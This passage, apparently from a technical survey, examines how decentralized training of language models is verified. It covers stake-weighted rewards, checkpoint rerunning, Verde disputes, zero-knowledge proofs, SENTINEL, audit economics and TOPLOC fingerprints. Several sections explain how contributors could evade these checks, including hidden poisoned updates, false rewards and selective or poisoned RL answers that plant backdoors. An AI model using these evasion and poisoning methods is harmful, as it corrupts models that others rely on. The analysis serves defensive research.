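Lui and Sun conclude that stake largely determines rewards and that good work matters much less. For validators, the strong link to stake is unsurprising, since the payment formula includes it. The conclusion is weaker for miners. Under the formulas Lui and Sun describe, a miner's payment depends on the validators' stake and scores, not on the miner's own stake. Successful miners may have more stake because they save what they earn. The trust score is also an imperfect measure of quality because it records how far validators agree about a miner, so it stays high if validators copy each other or all miss the same backdoor.

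Concentrated stake is a more direct concern for scoring. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, under 1% of wallets could together control 51% of the stake. Yuma Consensus protects against dishonest validators only while they hold less than half the stake, so a small group could approve whichever contributors it liked. Templar-1B relied on a single validator, the one with the most stake, to supply the list of top contributors.

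Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. They calculate that it would then take about 20% of wallets to control a majority of the counted stake, instead of 1–2%. Because the cap applies to each wallet, a large holder could avoid it by dividing its tokens among many wallets.

The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, which was also before the Covenant-72B run. They show how the network paid people from 2023 to early 2025, but not whether Gauntlet later rewarded the right contributors.

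### Paying for work instead of results

Macrocosmos has tried two other payment schemes on subnet 9. At first, each miner trained its own complete model, and the miner with the best model took all the rewards. Miners had reason to keep their models to themselves, because sharing one could help a rival win.

IOTA replaced this in June 2025 with a single model divided among the miners. It paid miners a fixed amount for each activation they processed, counted by completed backward passes. Each payment score expired after a fixed period. A long period made payments steadier but let dishonest miners stay longer, and the designers hoped to keep it below ten hours.

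Unlike Gauntlet, this scheme gives miners no reason to adjust their updates to a loss test. But it rewards them for claiming work they haven't done, so validators have to repeat part of a miner's work without warning. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* acknowledges that this leaves miners no freedom to improve the training method.

Macrocosmos also designed CLASP, which looks for miners whose involvement coincides with high losses. It sends texts through randomly chosen miners in each stage, records the final loss and calculates each miner's average. The dishonest miners stood out clearly in a toy simulation with five stages of five miners, but the simulation assumed that each one raised the loss by 10%, from 4.5 to 4.95, while ordinary losses varied with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a miner raised the loss by only 1%, a validator would need roughly 180 texts to distinguish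 the effect from chance. CLASP would also miss a backdoor that left ordinary losses unchanged, and it assumes that miners in different stages do not cooperate. Macrocosmos left CLASP out of the first release.

The June launch, with 15 billion weights in five stages, failed about two months after work on IOTA began. Cruz attributes the failure to overload and adversarial attacks but does not describe the attacks, so it is unclear whether the attackers wanted to collect unearned tokens or stop the run. Either way, the launch is evidence that simulations of stable payments did not prepare the system for real participants.

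From August 2025 to April 2026, Macrocosmos ran more than 700 experiments on a 1.5-billion-weight model divided into three stages. Cruz says Bittensor's adversarial setting helped strengthen the design. The company still runs an open swarm, Train at Home, which Cruz describes as a demonstration.

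## Checking that training work was really done

Organizers can specify the computation, including the starting weights, the training text and every setting, and check that the contributor carried it out. Gauntlet instead scores updates by their effect.

An update with a hidden backdoor can pass a loss test, but an exact check would reject it because it will not match the update that the prescribed text produces. However, exact checking prevents contributors from tuning their own settings, a freedom that may have helped Templar-1B learn faster. Correct computation can still produce a bad model if an attacker has poisoned the prescribed text, because honest contributors will train on it and every update will pass.

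### Repeating the work

The simplest check is to have a second machine do the same work and compare the results. *Sentinel*, a study from Pluralis (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that an earlier proposal to duplicate every worker in a pipeline catches every attacker but halves the speed of the run. Gorbunov and colleagues repeat only a random sample of the work, which takes much less computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues object that some attacks on a pipeline ruin the model within a few steps, before a sampled check is likely to catch them.

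Comparing results also assumes that two honest machines get the same answer, and often they do not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

because the format can represent numbers of that size only in steps of 8, and the 1 disappears in the rounding. GPUs split long sums among many threads, and different GPUs split them differently. Nous Research notes that even two GPUs of the same type may disagree slightly, and the differences build up over billions of operations. Its DisTrO optimizer adds more variation, because each contributor compresses its update using a slightly different copy of the model.

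A checker therefore has to accept results that are close enough. Nous Research proposes three measures of closeness. The Jaccard index compares which positions two compressed updates include. If each has 64 positions and they share 50, the index is 50/78, or about 64%. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between values, and the Hamming distance counts the positions where the updates differ. An attacker could get past any one of these measures, but would find it harder to get past all three. Nous acknowledges that a strict limit would reject honest work and that a loose one would let an attacker push the model steadily in one direction. It says researchers still need to measure how far the model could be pushed. The small shifts in *A Little Is Enough* worked because they stayed within this kind of natural variation.

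Another problem is that an update in a run like Covenant-72B depends on optimizer averages and compression leftovers that only its contributor has. If the optimizer keeps two averages per weight, as Adam does, the averages and leftovers take about 870 GB in 32-bit numbers. Sending them to a checker over a 500-megabit-per-second connection would take almost four hours, while a round lasted only about 20 minutes.

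A contributor could also hide a poisoned change in its leftovers during a round that nobody checks, then send it in a later round. A checker who repeated only the later round, starting from the leftovers the contributor supplied, would find no error. To detect the change, the checker would need a reliable record of the contributor's earlier rounds.

### What Psyche's witnesses confirm

Psyche uses the coordinator's random numbers to choose some contributors as witnesses. A witness records the results it has received in a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing which items belong to a set, and sends the filter to the coordinator.

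The filter begins as a row of zeros. To add an item, the witness runs several hash functions on it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets those positions to 1. To look up an item, anyone can run the same functions and check those positions. If any of them is 0, the item is missing, and if all are 1, it is probably there, though other items may have set the same positions. With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, about 0.8% of lookups for missing items wrongly succeed.

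This confirms that a result arrived, but not that it is correct. A file of random numbers also has a hash and enters the filter in the same way. Nous Research writes that witnesses verify the "liveness and correctness" of other contributors, but the mechanism it describes tests only whether they shared their results. Nous Research assigns recomputing and comparing results to a separate role, and calls a practical version of this "still an open problem". In *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, also writes that selected machines "should" recompute results, and lists the three similarity measures as options under study.

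The network rules that Nous describes therefore enforce participation. If too few witnesses confirm the results, training pauses. If enough contributors report that another has stopped responding, the coordinator removes it and gives its training text to others. Neither company describes an enforced test of correctness, although Nous may have added one since. Consilience relies on its whitelist to keep dishonest contributors out.

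### Rerunning parts of a recorded run

In Proof-of-Learning (Jia et al., 2021), the trainer saves checkpoints during a run and shares them with a verifier, which reruns the parts in which the weights changed most. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), the method assumes that honest training changes the weights in small steps, so a forged checkpoint should stand out as a large jump. The trainer needs storage for the checkpoints, and the verifier needs compute only for the parts it reruns.

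But a forger can try to exploit this rule by making a series of false checkpoints with no large jumps, which leaves the verifier little reason to pick the false parts. Arun and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on methods of this kind, and suggest that such methods may suit only low-value tasks. They cite *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues whose co-authors include all seven inventors of Proof-of-Learning.

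A related method, Proof-of-Training-Data, tests whether a checkpoint has briefly memorized the text the model was just trained on. This can show that the trainer used the declared text, but not that it used nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the method could not reliably detect added text, which an attacker would use to plant a backdoor.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

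Verde, developed at the company Gensyn, gives the same training task to two or more providers. If their final checkpoints have the same hash, the client accepts the result. If not, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

1. The providers send the referee hashes of the checkpoints they saved along the way. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge.
2. Both providers rerun that interval and save checkpoints more often. They repeat this until the dispute concerns a single training step.
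3. Each provider lists the operations in that step, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
4. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, they must show where it came from. The referee recomputes the operation only if they agree on everything except the output.

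With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training and need a few hundred gigabytes of storage for a model with 8 billion weights. With 100 checkpoints, they rerun less than 1.1% but need a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

An honest provider could lose a dispute because of rounding differences, so Verde requires results that match to the last bit. Gensyn's software library RepOps ensures this by fixing the order of additions. When it multiplies two matrices, it computes the entries of the result in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry in a set order, which slows the GPU down.

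| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-3.1-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Training Llama-3.1-1B | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with a small adapter | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |

Two providers with the faster GPU would therefore together need about 3.3 times as much computation as ordinary training of the 1-billion-weight model. RepOps also supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per provider, while each Covenant-72B contributor used at least eight GPUs. Arun and colleagues leave training on several GPUs to future work.

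Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one of the chosen providers is honest. If a fifth of all providers collude and the client picks two at random, both will be dishonest in about 4% of tasks. They can then submit the same wrong answer without triggering a dispute. Over 20 tasks, the chance of picking at least one such pair is about 56%. Arun and colleagues say that the system needs many providers who are unlikely to collude, and payments that make checking worthwhile.

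Disputes also take time. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) notes that blockchain systems of this type often allow several days for objections, since congestion or censorship may delay an honest challenger. If each round took 21 minutes, as in Covenant-72B, contributors would complete about 200 more rounds during a three-day window, all built on the disputed update.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

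A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that shows that someone carried out a specified computation correctly, without revealing private data. It relies on cryptography, so the checker doesn't need an honest second provider or a trusted chip. If the checker accepts a proof of the kind described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the provider can't have swapped training examples, skipped updates or altered settings.

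To make a proof, the prover rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime. It must first convert the model's weights to whole numbers or fixed-point values, so the proof covers the converted computation. It must also account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model, which used about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The step fitted on one 80 GB GPU only because the prover handled the layers one at a time.

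*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes less than a second per update for 10 million weights. Language models are far larger. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because it is long, it often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues with figures from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

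| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step with a small adapter | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step with a small adapter, on 2–4 GPUs | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
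| Loss of a finished model on chosen text, main operations only | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Loss of a finished model on chosen text, main operations only | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, so the main obstacle is the time needed to make one. The proving times in the second row, 122–249 seconds, are about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step itself. At that ratio, a contributor to Covenant-72B would need about two weeks to prove one 20-minute round, and probably longer, because full training changes every weight, not just an adapter's.

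Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by not proving the training. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer first commits to the finished weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, which prevents later changes. An auditor then chooses the test texts, and the trainer proves what loss the model reaches on them. The proof takes equally long whether the model trained for a day or a year. Like Gauntlet, the method would miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test texts. It could help an auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights, but contributors to a data-parallel run already have them and can measure the loss directly.

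### A fingerprint for every step

Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, records every training update and reruns some of them. At each update, the trainer's software hashes the data and the optimizer's state. It also multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the result, which is much faster than hashing every weight. Each record includes a signed link to the previous one, so the trainer cannot later replace a step without breaking the chain. The system reruns a random sample of updates, 1% in the tests, to check that they followed the declared procedure.

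In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of text added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient for poisoning. They also tried to alter a finished 100-million-weight model without changing its fingerprint, but each attempt either failed to change the model's behavior meaningfully or damaged its ordinary predictions.

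The system is good at catching repeated cheating but poor at catching a single false update. If it replays 1% of updates, one false update goes undetected 99% of the time, 100 all go undetected about 37% of the time, and 500 all go undetected less than 1% of the time.

The verifier needs the full initial state (the starting weights and the optimizer's starting values) because the chain of fingerprints has to begin from a state it can check. This is reasonable when one company wants to prove its training to outsiders, the use Liu and Sharma designed the system for. The system might also suit a data-parallel run. A newcomer could start with empty leftovers and new optimizer averages, so the verifier would know its initial state and could follow the chain from there. That would keep participants from using compression to hide cheating, but nobody has tested the system this way.

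A more serious weakness for open runs is that the practical version relies on a small program that signs the records on the trainer's computer. Its code is deliberately hard to read, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can neither copy its behavior nor modify it. Their formal version replaces this assumption with a cryptographic proof, but they chose the obfuscated program for speed. In a permissionless run, the people the program is supposed to check would control the computers it runs on. An enclave could protect it, but the organizers would then have to trust the chip maker.

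### Watching the traffic between stages

In a pipeline-parallel run, the next stage uses a worker's activations almost at once, so a check that takes minutes comes too late. SENTINEL, the method in Dolatabadi and colleagues' paper, tests whether the messages between stages look normal. It runs on the trainers that relay them. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations h:

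mₜ = 0.9 × mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × (average of h over the stage's workers)

The verifier measures how far each new message is from the previous average in four ways, including the average difference in value and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. If any measure falls outside the range seen over the last 100 steps, the verifier flags the worker. Five flags lead to a ban, though 100 clean steps in a row erase one flag. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. The verifier then instructs later stages to ignore the affected batch and sends stored average gradients back through the pipeline, so the attacker notices nothing unusual. Gradients get the same test, with slightly different settings.

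The organizers must run the first 1,000 steps with honest workers only, so that the averages and limits start from clean data. Dolatabadi and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that organizers commonly start a run on their own machines before admitting the public. They also assume that the trainers and the first and last stages are honest and that attackers make up less than half of each middle stage.

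In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 600 million weights on 128 workers for 5,000 steps. Two of the eight workers in each stage were attackers.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
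| Gradients replaced by random numbers | 100% | 3.818 | 9.595 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 79% | 3.954 | 4.174 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| 10% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.982 | 3.994 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues emphasize that the attacks SENTINEL missed did little harm. But a loss of 3.98 instead of 3.82 means about 18% higher perplexity, and the test covered only 4,000 steps after the warm-up. In a real run, an undetected attacker could continue much longer.

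Results were less consistent with larger models. With 1.2 billion weights, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers who added random noise to their activations. In another test at that size, it caught everyone who sent old activations, but nearly two of every three workers it flagged were honest. With 4 billion weights and 176 workers, it caught 69% of attackers in a mixture of attacks, and the loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without attacks.

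Organizers can try to keep attackers in the minority by assigning workers to stages at random. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers this can tolerate. With five stages of 16 machines, roughly the shape of the open part of Pluralis-8B, it guarantees an honest majority in every stage with 99% confidence only if at most four of the 80 machines are malicious. The formula is conservative, so a run may well survive more attackers, but it gives no guarantee when a quarter or more of the machines are malicious, as in the experiments.

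SENTINEL also cannot prove that a worker did the prescribed computation, because a worker can send a normal-looking message without doing it. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover backdoors.

### How often to audit

If organizers can repeat a contributor's work reliably, they may not need to do so every round. Suppose that honest work costs C per round and earns a reward R. The contributor has also deposited stake D, which it loses if an audit catches it cheating. Cheating here means submitting an invented update that costs nothing to make. With an audit probability p, the two choices earn on average

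honest work: R − C

cheating: (1 − p) × R − p × D

Cheating stops paying when

p > C / (R + D)

A server at $50 an hour costs about $17 for 20 minutes. The table assumes that the reward is $20 per round and that an audit costs as much as the original work.

| Deposit | Audit rate needed | Average audit cost per contributor per round | Chance of 20 rounds without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | $14.45 | Practically zero |
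| $100 | 14% | $2.41 | 5% |
| $1,000 | 1.7% | $0.28 | 71% |
| $10,000 | 0.17% | $0.03 | 97% |

A deposit of $1,000 makes auditing cheap, but the formula holds only if audits always catch cheating. If audits miss half of the cheats, organizers need to run twice as many. Audits may also fail honest work, for instance because two GPUs rounded differently. At the audit rates in the table, honest contributors would lose their whole $3 profit if about 18% of audits of honest work wrongly found cheating. Even a much lower error rate could deter volunteers, who might lose $1,000 through no fault of their own. Someone also has to pay the auditors and make sure that they do the work, because they may be tempted to copy others' results, as Bittensor validators have done.

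Above all, the formula assumes that the cheat wants the money. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues explain that rewards and penalties push participants toward profit-seeking behavior, and that designers of systems such as Ethereum rely on this. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may gladly do all the work and lose the deposit. If the backdoor is worth V to the attacker, and an audit can stop the update before it enters the model, the audit rate must exceed

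V / (V + R + D)

Deterring an attacker who has a $1,000 deposit and would gain $100,000 from a backdoor requires auditing 99% of rounds. If the audit finishes only after the update has entered the model, even auditing every round would not deter this attacker, who would lose at most $1,020.

The last column of the table shows the tradeoff. Larger deposits let organizers audit less often, which saves money but gives more time to an attacker willing to lose the deposit. With a $1,000 deposit and the minimum audit rate, such an attacker would have a 71% chance of poisoning 20 rounds in a row, about seven hours of training, without any of them being checked.

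## Checking reinforcement-learning samples from untrusted machines

Auditing a round of pre-training takes about as much computing power as the round itself, but checking a rollout takes much less. A model writes an answer one token at a time and runs all its layers again for each token. A validator can pass all the tokens of a finished answer through the model together, which uses a GPU more efficiently. Jaghouar and colleagues report that validators in INTELLECT-2 could check answers up to 100 times faster than workers wrote them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of ways to verify a model's output, estimates that a GPU typically processes only 3–5 times as many tokens per second when checking an answer as when writing one. At four times the speed, checking every answer would take a quarter as much computing power as writing them, which is a good reason to check a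 random sample, as Prime Intellect did.

Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines because workers upload text, which is far smaller than an update, and because generating text needs less memory than training. Outsiders never compute an update, so an attacker can influence the model only through the answers it submits and a few numbers attached to them. A validator can inspect these more easily than the billions of numbers in an update.

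### One answer, from download to training

In INTELLECT-2, an answer went through these stages:

1. The worker asked Prime Intellect's server which training step to work on. The server named the earliest step that was still short of answers.
2. The worker downloaded the weights for that step and verified their checksum.
3. It computed a seed, a starting number for a random-number generator, which determined the problems it had to solve.
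4. It generated the answers and saved a short fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens.
5. It graded its own answers, by comparing results with known solutions in mathematics and by running tests on the code in programming problems.
6. It uploaded a file with its results. An entry on the blockchain then told the validators that the file was ready.
7. A validator checked the file. If the file failed, the worker lost its stake and its place in the run.
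8. The training cluster read the accepted files and computed the update. It also recalculated how likely each token was, because the inference software's own values were not numerically stable.

In the experiment with shorter answers, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the weights went out. Validators usually finished within a minute, and after about 22 minutes the cluster had enough checked answers for a step.

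### Fingerprints of the computation

A worker can save money by running a smaller or less precise model than the one it received. TOPLOC, the fingerprint method in stage 4, is meant to detect this. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, most of whom work at Prime Intellect, describe the method in *TOPLOC* (2025).

A language model's last layer outputs a list of numbers, called the final hidden state, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers for each token. Changing the weights, the prompt or the numerical precision alters them. Storing all these numbers would take 262 KB for every 32 tokens, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values of one hidden state in every 32.

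The worker does not store these values and their positions separately, which would take six bytes for each pair. Instead it finds a polynomial P, in modular arithmetic, for which

P(position) = value

holds for all 128 pairs. A polynomial with 128 coefficients can always pass through 128 points. At two bytes per coefficient, and with the modulus included, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

The validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest values and compares them with P at the same positions. Small differences are normal because GPUs round differently. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The validator rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas and rejects the answer if the average difference is more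 than 10 units or the median is more than 8.

TOPLOC builds its fingerprints from the largest values because rounding mostly disturbs small ones. In a test with 2,000 answers, the exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values and 91.5% of all 4,096. Computing the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%. Ong and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take 23 days to make and 18 days to check.

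The table shows the worst results for honest workers and the best results for cheats in their tests. The limit is 38.

| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model on different GPUs | At most 20 | All accepted |
| Correct model with different attention software | At most 28 | All accepted |
| Another model | At least 125 | All rejected |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 | All rejected |
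| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 | All rejected |
| Short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 | All rejected |

Ong and colleagues therefore report no false positives or false negatives. They chose the limits after studying some of the same results, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the method would probably catch these cheats on new data too.

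Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that 8-bit numbers are hard to distinguish from the usual 16-bit format unless the worker and the validator use the same hardware and software. They also expect light fine-tuning to be hard to notice, and they did not test compression of the key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues nevertheless write that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. Karvonen and colleagues disagree and blame TOPLOC's use of the same limits for all models. When they trained a classifier on the same fingerprints, it recognized 4-bit models from a few tokens. This suggests that the fingerprints contain enough information and that the limits are the problem.

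### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A matching fingerprint shows that a text and a hidden state belong together, but not that the model wrote the text. A worker could take an answer from anywhere, run it through the correct model once and submit a valid fingerprint. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar method, grail Proof, which uses the 32 largest values and stores four bytes per token. It has the same weakness because it also checks hidden states, not how the tokens were chosen.

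Prime Intellect added four checks. The first targets workers who let a smaller model write the answer and use the real one only for the fingerprint. The validator calculates how likely the real model was to choose each submitted token. In honest answers, most of these probabilities are near 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, because the smaller model often chose tokens that were unlikely under the real one. Jaghouar and colleagues report no detection rates for this test. It examines the overall distribution of probabilities, so a few odd tokens in an answer of several thousand would hardly affect the result.

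The second check targets workers who cut answers short, since long answers take more compute to generate. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. A dishonest worker can still stop early whenever the probability is above this threshold. If it is 15%, for example, an honest worker would stop there only 15% of the time, but a dishonest one can stop every time.

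The rule can also penalize honest workers. In *Gumbel Substitution*, a paper on a later network, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) found honest answers to instruction-following tasks where the ending had a probability of only 0.0000007. They concluded that a fixed minimum would reject good work. Answers to mathematics problems may end more predictably.

The third check keeps workers from choosing easy problems or submitting old ones again. The worker's seed is

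seed = worker's address × step + number of files already submitted in this step

and the validator repeats the calculation to see which problems the worker should have solved. A worker can calculate the seed in advance, however, so someone with several addresses could compare their problems and use the address with the most convenient ones.

The fourth check verifies that the file has the correct format, so that it cannot crash the training software, and that all reported numbers, including the rewards, fall within preset bounds.

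### Who decides whether an answer is correct

Jaghouar and colleagues report that workers calculated the rewards for their own answers and validators checked only that these rewards were within bounds. They describe no stage in which a validator or the training cluster recalculated a reward. A worker could therefore generate answers honestly, pass every test of the computation and report false rewards within those bounds.

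INTELLECT-2 used a learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the worker reverses the grades, the wrong answers get +0.58 and the correct ones −1.73, so training pushes the model away from correct answers. Both sets of advantages fall within the same range, so a bounds check cannot tell them apart.

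INTELLECT-2's bounds also had to be fairly wide because the reward included a penalty of 0.0003 for every token by which an answer missed a requested length. A wrong answer that missed by 2,000 tokens would legitimately earn −0.6, and one that missed by 10,000 would earn −3.

Prime Intellect could close this gap with little computation. A validator needs almost none to count tokens and compare a mathematical result with the known solution. Running tests on submitted code takes more and requires an isolated machine, which may explain why the workers ran the tests. On the network that Fanucci and El Hassani describe, the coordinator grades every answer and never accepts a worker's own grade.

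### Choosing among honest answers

Even with correct grades, a worker could influence training by choosing which answers to submit. The seed in INTELLECT-2 determined the problems but, as Jaghouar and colleagues describe it, not the random choices made while generating answers. A worker could therefore generate many answers to a problem and submit only those with a particular feature. They would pass all the checks because the model would have written each of them.

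If the feature appears in a fraction p of the model's answers, filling 16 places takes 16/p attempts on average.

| Share of answers with the feature | Attempts needed for 16 answers | Cost compared with honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64 | 4 times |
| 2% | 800 | 50 times |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 10,000 times |

By choosing which samples to submit, a worker can, with modest extra computation, strengthen a habit the model already has, but cannot teach the model a phrase it almost never writes.

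*Hail to the Thief* tested selection of this kind. The attacker asked the model each question 80 times and submitted the longest of the highest-reward answers. After honest participants trained on these answers, their models' answers became more than twice as long. Neither of the study's two defenses stopped the attack, because the submitted answers were correct and came from the model itself. A limit on answer length would help, but it would also exclude some honest reasoning.

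### Poisoned answers

An attacker who wants to plant something unusual has to write it into the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning using GRPO with rule-based rewards has no human preference data for an attacker to corrupt, but this protects training only if the organizers trust the machines that generate the answers.

GRPO's design helps attackers when the machines generating samples can't be trusted. It gives one advantage to the whole answer, so if the final result is correct, training reinforces every token, including any that an attacker added.

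*Hail to the Thief* measured how far such additions spread. Four models with 1.5 billion weights each trained together on mathematics or programming problems, and one hostile model supplied a quarter of the answers. The study tested two defenses. The first rejected an answer if any token was not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The second used another language model, with 14 billion weights, to judge each answer.

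| What the attacker added | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers after 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum | In about 90% of relevant answers | Failed | Worked only after about 50 iterations |
| A call to an outside code library | In more than half of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Unnecessary length | Answers more than twice as long | Failed | Failed |

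The false sum passed the token check because the model gave the wrong digit a low but not negligible probability. The 14-billion-weight judge model accepted under 4% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, but only about 75% of good answers from the original dataset. A 32-billion-weight judge accepted 96% of the good answers, but also 37% of those with the irrelevant phrase.

Keeping the solutions secret did not help either. The attacker generated several answers to each problem, took the most common result as the correct one and added its own material. The researchers repeated two attacks this way, and both worked as well as before.

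INTELLECT-2's checks would probably have missed a short addition to a long answer. The fingerprint would match if the worker ran the altered text through the correct model, and a few unlikely tokens would not form a visible cluster. The workers also reported advantages, which suggests that one worker wrote all 16 answers to a problem. *Hail to the Thief* found this arrangement the easier of two to attack, because the attack worked even when hostile participants supplied a much smaller share of the answers.

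The attack would probably have spread more slowly in INTELLECT-2. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about a 67th of the rate in *Hail to the Thief*, and its model was about 20 times as large. An attacker would also have needed a substantial share of the answers. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 providers of computing power, so the average provider supplied about 6%. Fast machines delivered answers earlier, so they could supply more.

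### Fixing the random choices in advance

Organizers can remove most of a worker's freedom by fixing the random numbers it uses to write an answer. Karvonen and colleagues use this idea in Token-DiFR.

At each position, a language model gives every possible next token v a score ℓᵥ. A common way to choose one is to add a random number gᵥ to each score and take the token with the highest total:

choice = the token with the largest ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ

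T is the temperature, which controls how varied the text is. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this method picks tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. If the worker and the validator generate those numbers from the same seed, they should choose the same token unless rounding changes a close result.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where a token didn't match, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. The validator measures how far each submitted token's total is below the highest total and averages this gap over many tokens. The average distinguished a 4-bit model from the correct one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache usually took 1,000–5,000 tokens. INTELLECT-2 requested answers of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, so a few answers would have been enough for either test.

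Detection became harder when the researchers accepted output from several kinds of GPU as honest. For one model with 30 billion weights, the standard score could not reliably detect sampling at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated fault that replaced 1% of the tokens with a random choice between the model's two most likely tokens. A careful attacker might make similarly small changes. Giving more weight to rare, large differences restored good detection in both cases.

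Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, which compresses hidden states by multiplying them by a shared random matrix. It detected a 4-bit model from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than existing fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the model wrote the text.

Fixing the random numbers also stops a worker from generating many answers and keeping the best, because almost any other answer to the same problem would fail the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues designed the method for customers who buy answers from a provider, not for training.

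### Training on the trainer's own choices

Gumbel Substitution applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Fanucci and El Hassani, of the Bittensor subnet Reliquary, use public random numbers both to check the workers and to change what the model learns.

The coordinator fixes the random numbers for every position in an answer. These numbers depend on the problem, the checkpoint and the answer's place in its group, but not on the worker, so a second account would receive the same ones. For each position in the finished answer, the trainer calculates which token its own model would have chosen with the same random numbers. It trains the model on these tokens and uses the worker's text only as context. If a worker inserts a token that the trainer's model would not have chosen, training does not directly reinforce it.

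Substitution also addresses a problem with honest workers. Their precision and checkpoints differ slightly from the trainer's, so ordinary training gradually pulls the model toward the workers' versions. According to Fanucci and El Hassani, recalculating the token probabilities, as INTELLECT-2's cluster did, does not prevent this. In a test with a 2-billion-weight model and workers that differed strongly from the trainer, ordinary training collapsed after about 40 steps, while the model trained with substitution remained stable and solved about 80% of the problems. In a more realistic test with 8-bit workers, ordinary training did not collapse in the 120-step run and scored about 0.05 higher than substitution.

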